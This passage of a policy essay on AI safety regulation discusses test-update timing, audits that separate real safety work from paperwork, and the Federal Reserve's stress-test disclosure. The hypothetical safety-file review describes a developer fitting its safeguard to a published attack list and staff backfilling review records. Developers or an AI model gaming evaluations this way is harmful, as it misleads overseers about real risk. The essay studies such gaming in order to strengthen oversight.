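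A useful order with an end date could lapse while officials are busy or under pressure from developers, but orders without one can last much longer than anyone planned. The NRC issued its main post-Fukushima orders in March 2012, and the commissioners did not approve the permanent rule until January 2019. Requiring the regulator to announce, a month before expiry, whether it will renew the order could reduce both risks.

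The best arrangement for this rule is probably to change it on a fixed date each year, with emergency orders available between those dates. The emergency power would need strict limits, since the British and Dutch governments found it hard to follow even their own flexible timetables. Monthly emergency orders would create the constant change that the annual date is meant to prevent.

### When speed should win

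AI capabilities change so quickly that a test list updated once a year could be out of date for most of that year. Marino and Lane (2026) similarly argue in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* that by the time human reviewers finish assessing an AI system, its developer has probably changed it. They conclude that only software can keep AI systems in compliance, with one program checking a system continuously and another repairing any faults the first one finds.

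Part of the answer is that the annual date applies only to the test list, not to the developer's duty. Under the imagined rule, a developer that learned in April about attacks by groups of agents would have to address them at once, because the general duty covers any way the model could help cause mass harm. The regulator could enforce that duty before settling on a standard test, although developers would disagree about how much checking was enough.

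Amending the list faster also helps little if developers still need seven months to set up each test. Shortening the setup time would help more. If shared software cut it to six weeks, a change every three months would leave an average of 0.5 changes in progress at a time, which is fewer than annual changes leave with a seven-month setup. A regulator could then update the list more often without overloading anyone.

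Marino and Lane propose a plan but don't test working software, and they acknowledge serious obstacles. A checker that wrongly approves a system could allow harm, and nobody yet has a reliable way to verify all the information from outside suppliers. Software also can't easily check for a hazard that nobody has described. Engineers would still need time to understand a new test, even if a program ran it.

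Regulators should act quickly when waiting would expose people to severe, irreversible harm and developers can do something useful within weeks. Suppose that waiting 11 months carries a 2% chance of an attack that would cause $10 billion of damage. An emergency order that halves this risk would prevent an expected $100 million of damage, so it is clearly worthwhile if it costs developers $20 million. If the chance is only 0.1%, the order prevents an expected $5 million of damage and costs more than it saves. These numbers would be very uncertain in practice, and a regulator shouldn't wait for precise ones if the public lacks basic protection. An American court similarly barred the Nuclear Regulatory Commission from considering cost when ensuring that basic level of protection.

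Regulators should also close loopholes quickly, because advance notice gives companies time to use them. The British guidance made an exception for this, and in the break-even example a loophole was less worth finding if it soon closed. If an existing test still works, a somewhat more accurate one can wait for the next fixed date.

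## Checking that safety work is real and keeping engineers involved

Even when a regulator times its rules well, it still has to distinguish between firms like the two infusion-pump makers, whose documents looked much the same although only one had made its pumps safer. Boards and auditors face the same problem because they also learn about safety work mostly from documents. They can look for evidence that is hard to produce without doing the work, and they can run tests that firms can't fully predict. But engineers who feel distrusted may stop doing the careful work that no inspector asks for, so a checking system also has to give them some say in how they reduce a hazard.

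### Questions that separate work from paperwork

| Question | How a firm could fake a good answer | How to make faking harder |
|---|---|---|
| Did a review ever change a design or delay a release? | Plant an easy fault for reviewers to find, or credit the review with a delay that had another cause | Compare the product before and after the review, and ask who objected and when |
| Do risk estimates match later outcomes? | Keep the estimates vague, or define incidents so narrowly that few count | Fix the number and the definition in advance, and have an outsider count |
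| Do engineers' accounts match the documents? | Coach the staff or choose who speaks | Pick names from the code history and ask about particular tests |
| Does practice hold between inspections? | Fill in the records just before a visit | Check when staff created each record, and visit unannounced |

A genuine review may change nothing, since good engineers fix most faults beforehand. Suppose one release in ten reaches review with a serious fault that a competent reviewer would catch. The chance of five releases in a row without such a fault is 59%, so five reviews without changes are little evidence of a sham. The chance of 40 in a row is about 1.5%, and a firm with that record should have to explain it. Expensive changes are the most convincing evidence that reviews are genuine, as when OpenAI shelved a finished model.

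Comparing estimates with outcomes exposed the German banks' underreporting, but it works badly for rare disasters. A developer that puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 will probably see none next year, even if the true chance is 1 in 100. Auditors can check predictions about more frequent events, such as how often a safeguard fails, but they need a large sample. A safeguard that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of stopping 300 attacks in a row.

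Interviews can show whether anyone had the time and skill to do what the documents describe. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* discusses a few studies of fields such as finance, hiring and healthcare, where organizations formally required fairness testing but rarely gave it systematic support or qualified staff. An auditor could ask who ran a test, how long it took and what that person needed but didn't get.

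Closer monitoring can also backfire. Leitner and Yilmaz (2019), in *Regulating a model*, analyse a bank that can build several risk models and choose which ones to show its regulator. The regulator can find the others by monitoring the bank, but monitoring leads the bank to produce less information. Similarly, an AI developer that expects auditors to read every internal test might run fewer tests. Auditors can reduce this problem by giving a firm credit for faults it found, recorded and fixed itself.

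In the 35 studies that Ishwardat and colleagues reviewed, inspections had a better record than penalties, which had mixed results. The review was not systematic and did not examine how often rules changed. A Dutch financial regulator paid for most of it.

### What the Federal Reserve kept secret

For more than a decade, the Federal Reserve tested large American banks with models it didn't fully reveal. These stress tests project each bank's losses and income over nine quarters in a hypothetical severe recession. Since 2020, the results have helped set each bank's stress capital buffer, the capital it must hold above the minimum requirement. The buffer equals the projected fall in the bank's capital ratio plus a year of planned dividends. If capital is projected to fall from 12% to 9% of risk-weighted assets and the dividends equal 0.5%, the buffer is 3.5%.

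Banks received the recession scenario by February 15 each year, and the Fed described its models in an appendix to the annual results. In 2019 the Fed began to publish more, including lists of the variables that mattered most, according to its *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025), but it still withheld the complete models.

Duke University's *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020) quotes Daniel Tarullo, who argued in 2016, as a Fed governor, that full disclosure of the stress-test models would let banks take risks in areas the test captured poorly. For example, if a bank knew that the models treated mortgages in every region alike, it could lend more where house prices were most likely to collapse. It would earn higher interest without the test showing any extra loss.

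### Whether the results became predictable

The Federal Reserve's stress test results became predictable even though its models were secret. In *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?*, Glasserman and Tangirala (2015) found that banks' projected losses in 2013 were almost perfectly correlated with their projected losses in 2014. Part of this correlation probably reflects size, since a bank with ten times as many loans will lose far more dollars in any recession.

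Their comparison of two recession scenarios from the 2014 test avoids that problem by using loss rates (losses as a percentage of loans). For each of 30 banks, they plotted the loss rates for up to seven kinds of loan under the milder scenario against those under the harsher one. A straight line explained 96% of the variation on average. Bank of America's projected losses, for instance, were a little more than 25% worse under the harsher scenario for every kind of loan. Although each scenario contained 252 numbers (28 economic variables over nine quarters), the harsher one worked much like a scaled-up version of the milder one.

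The test's results could be predictable even if banks didn't game it, because results should stay similar when a bank's loans and the Fed's scenarios do. But Glasserman and Tangirala note that banks also had reasons to avoid investments the test penalized and to bring their own risk assessments into line with the Fed's.

Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's research blog, found no sign of such alignment in 2014. If anything, the banks' own projections of loan losses had moved further from the Fed's. But the Fed had just changed how it projected loan portfolio growth, which may have hidden any convergence.

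Glasserman and Tangirala recommend more varied scenarios. This would address the weakness they found more directly than keeping the equations secret, because a bank can learn to expect the same kind of recession every year without seeing the equations.

### The fairness objection and the move to disclosure

Banks objected that a test they couldn't examine was setting their capital requirements. Industry groups sued, calling the tests too opaque (ABA Banking Journal, 2025). Bowman (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, agreed that the programme had limited transparency, "unreasonable year-over-year volatility" and no meaningful appeals process.

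The results can be both predictable and volatile. Banks may keep roughly the same ranking even as one bank's buffer rises from 3% to 4%. A bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets would then need another $10 billion of capital.

In the formal model in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2023), banks game a stress test if the regulator reveals it, but if the regulator hides it, they may avoid socially valuable investments for fear of failing. The regulator could solve this underinvestment by making the test easier, although partial disclosure is sometimes better. The model covers uncertainty about a test but not how often the test changes.

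| Date | Step towards disclosure |
|---|---|
| December 2024 | The Fed announces that it will propose changes, and banking groups sue |
| October 2025 | The Fed publishes its models' equations and coefficients and proposes public comment on the scenarios every year |
| February 2026 | The Fed keeps banks' existing buffers until 2027 |
| September 2026 | The Fed's board adopts the reforms by six votes to one |
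| 2028 | Buffers start to use the average of two years' results |

Michael Barr, a Fed governor and former vice chair for supervision, cast the dissenting vote. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, Barr (2025) predicted that banks would move into assets whose risks the published models underestimated, and would invest less in their own risk management. He also expected banks to object to whatever raises their requirements and stay quiet about whatever lowers them, so requirements would only move down. He pointed out that the Fed acknowledged in its proposal that gaming would increase but did not estimate the effect on capital.

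Barr also warned that annual consultation would make the tests stagnate. When the Fed froze the buffers, he said this was already happening (Barr, 2026, *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*). According to Bloomberg's *Fed Unveils Stress Test Criteria as Agency Overhauls Exams* (2026), the Fed froze them because it wanted public feedback before calculating new ones.

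Campbell (2026) reports in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* that the banks' combined capital fell less in the June 2026 test than in any year since the 2020 reform. Barr had already described the proposed 2026 scenario as mild by past standards, and the banks may have been stronger, so the smaller fall was not necessarily due to disclosure.

Campbell (2026) reports the September vote in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*. A fuller account, 鲍's *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, adds that the Fed expects the changes to halve the yearly volatility of capital requirements without materially changing their overall level. Averaging results over two years could achieve much of that reduction without disclosure. If a bank's results varied randomly around a stable level, averaging alone would halve the typical year-to-year change. But the buffer would respond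 more slowly when a bank actually became riskier.

Another change makes the test harder to game. Banks with large trading businesses will face two sets of market shocks each year, and the Fed will count whichever causes the larger loss. A bank that arranges its positions to survive one set may still do badly under the other.

Barr proposed tying capital levels less closely to the test results, according to Bloomberg's *Fed’s Barr Offers Alternative Reforms to Big-Bank Stress Test* (2025). The test could then stay demanding and flexible, but a bad result would raise a bank's capital requirement by less, so the bank might take the test less seriously.

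An AI regulator could publish which danger it tests for, how it scores the test and last year's test cases, and keep only this year's cases secret. After the test, it could show each developer the cases its model failed and let the developer challenge them before an independent panel. The regulator would have to write new cases each year, since developers can train models on the old ones. New cases would add little to the burden of rule changes if developers could run them on the same equipment.

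### Discretion and outside testing

The main argument for management-based rules is that engineers usually know more than a regulator about their own system. The best-known study measuring the effect of such rules, Lori Bennear's *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007), covered about 31,000 American manufacturing plants, some of them in the 14 states that required plants to plan reductions in toxic chemicals. Plants subject to these rules cut their toxic releases by roughly 30% more than other plants, but the effect faded after about six years.

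That is a large effect for rules that mostly required planning. It could have faded because plants had already made the cheap improvements, or because the plans had become routine paperwork. Plants also reported their own releases. The study compared having such a rule with not having one, so it can't show what revising the rule would do.

The evidence on professional autonomy comes from less closely related settings. For *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (2021), Bandiera, Best and colleagues worked with the government of Punjab, Pakistan, to give some procurement officers more authority over purchases. The officers paid 9% less for goods of the same quality, and the saving was larger where the officials who checked their purchases tended to delay approvals. *Management of Bureaucrats and Public Service Delivery* (Rasul and Rogger, 2018) found a similar pattern across 4,700 Nigerian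 public projects. Organizations whose autonomy score was one standard deviation higher completed 18% more of their projects, while those with heavier incentives and monitoring completed 14% fewer.

The Nigerian figures are correlations, so the explanation may be that well-run organizations grant more autonomy. More importantly, discretion is more dangerous in safety engineering because a bad decision may go unnoticed for years, whereas anyone can compare the price of printer paper or see whether a well exists.

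The German banks used their discretion to understate their risks, which is the obvious argument against allowing it. But they understated risk less for the few companies that had an outside credit rating. This suggests keeping the discretion but adding a measurement that the firm doesn't control.

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and remeasured some of the readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report a factory as compliant when it wasn't. The factories also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations.

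The experiment changed several things together, so it can't show which mattered most. It also relied on a harm that instruments can measure, and an AI evaluator may need the developer's help just to set up a test. Still, it supports letting firms choose how to reduce a risk while someone else chooses and pays the tester.

### Measures that keep engineers involved

Ishwardat and colleagues cite a study in which healthcare workers who had enough time and thought compliance was important followed hand hygiene standards better. In another study they cite, farmers' professional identity helped predict how responsibly they used medicines on livestock. If the same is true of engineers, a regulator should avoid treating them only as potential rule-breakers.

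Each rule change should come with a short explanation of the failure or discovery that prompted it. In a 1990 study of an American manufacturer, the psychologist Jerald Greenberg compared two plants that cut pay by 15% for ten weeks. Theft rose at both, but by much less at the plant where a manager explained the cut fully and with regret. The study covered only two plants and concerned pay rather than safety rules, but it suggests that people judge a burden partly by how well someone justifies it.

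**Involving engineers in drafting.** An explanation may not be enough when people have to learn a new way of working. In the 1940s, Lester Coch and John French studied a Virginia pyjama factory that often changed its sewing jobs. For one change, managers explained the new job to a group of 18 workers as usual, while two smaller groups helped design their new jobs. In the first 40 days, 17% of the group that only heard the explanation quit, and its output hardly recovered. Nobody quit in the other two groups, and their output rose about 14% above its old level. A later experiment in a Norwegian shoe factory found no such gain in output, so the effect may depend on the workplace.

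Engineers who help draft a rule could also weaken it to suit their employer. Barr's one-way ratchet describes this risk well. A regulator can counter it by asking every participant which hazards the draft misses, including engineers from universities and rival firms, and making the final decision itself.

**Allowing justified alternatives.** American employers can ask the Occupational Safety and Health Administration for permission to depart from a standard. They must show that their method is at least as safe and tell their employees about the request. An AI rule could similarly let engineers replace a prescribed test if they show that the replacement catches more planted faults. The regulator would need to answer quickly, or engineers would run the worse test to avoid the wait.

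**Retiring old requirements.** The regulator should state which hazard each required test addresses and set a date when the requirement lapses unless renewed. If for three years a newer test has caught everything the old one caught, engineers can reasonably ask to drop the old one. The regulator should be slower to drop a test for a rare disaster, since it may find nothing for years and still be worth running.

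In 2001 Denmark let air traffic controllers report mistakes confidentially and without punishment. Reports to the country's air traffic service rose from about 15 a year to 980 in the first year. Most of the rise must reflect a greater willingness to report, because flying can't have become 65 times more dangerous. If a regulator punished firms for having more reports, it would soon receive fewer.

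California's AI law requires large developers to give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns. It also bars retaliation against employees who report serious dangers, but only if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on a product team who happens to notice the same danger may have to rely on general whistleblower law.

### A review of one safety file

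A hypothetical developer sells an AI agent that writes and runs code. An auditor reads its safety file, checks the code history and interviews engineers chosen from that history.

| Entry in the file | What the auditor finds | Does it count as evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| A 60-page safety policy and 212 training certificates | Both are genuine | No, because they don't show what anyone did afterwards |
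| Minutes of a May review that delayed a release by three weeks | An engineer found that the agent could read stored passwords; the code history shows the fix and a new test | Yes, strong evidence of a real change |
| A test in which the safeguard stopped all 300 attacks | The attacks came from a published list | Weak, because the developer could have trained on the list |
| An outside laboratory's test with 200 unpublished attacks | Six succeeded, or 3% | Yes, and it shows a remaining weakness |
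| A request to replace a prescribed test | The new test caught nine of ten planted faults and the old one caught four | Yes, if the auditor can repeat the comparison |
| 26 weekly reviews of the agent's security alerts | Staff created 19 of the records in the three days before the audit | Yes, but against the developer |
| A forecast of at most ten misuse incidents a month, with seven recorded | Two engineers say nobody has read the alerts since a colleague left in August | No, because nobody was looking for incidents |

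Luck can't explain the difference between the two attack tests. If the safeguard let 3% of the published attacks through, the chance of it stopping all 300 would be about 1 in 10,000. Either the laboratory's attacks were harder or the developer had fitted its safeguard to the published list. A third test with fresh attacks of similar difficulty could help show which.

The developer's work on passwords was substantive, though its alert reviews had become symbolic by the autumn. The lapse may have begun with an unfilled vacancy, but somebody later created records to hide it. The auditor should ask the developer to name a new person to read the alerts. The auditor should also have an outsider examine a sample of the alerts that have arrived since August, and should return unannounced within two months. Checking the alerts directly keeps the finding from depending on the two engineers' word,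 so the developer has less reason to work out who they were.
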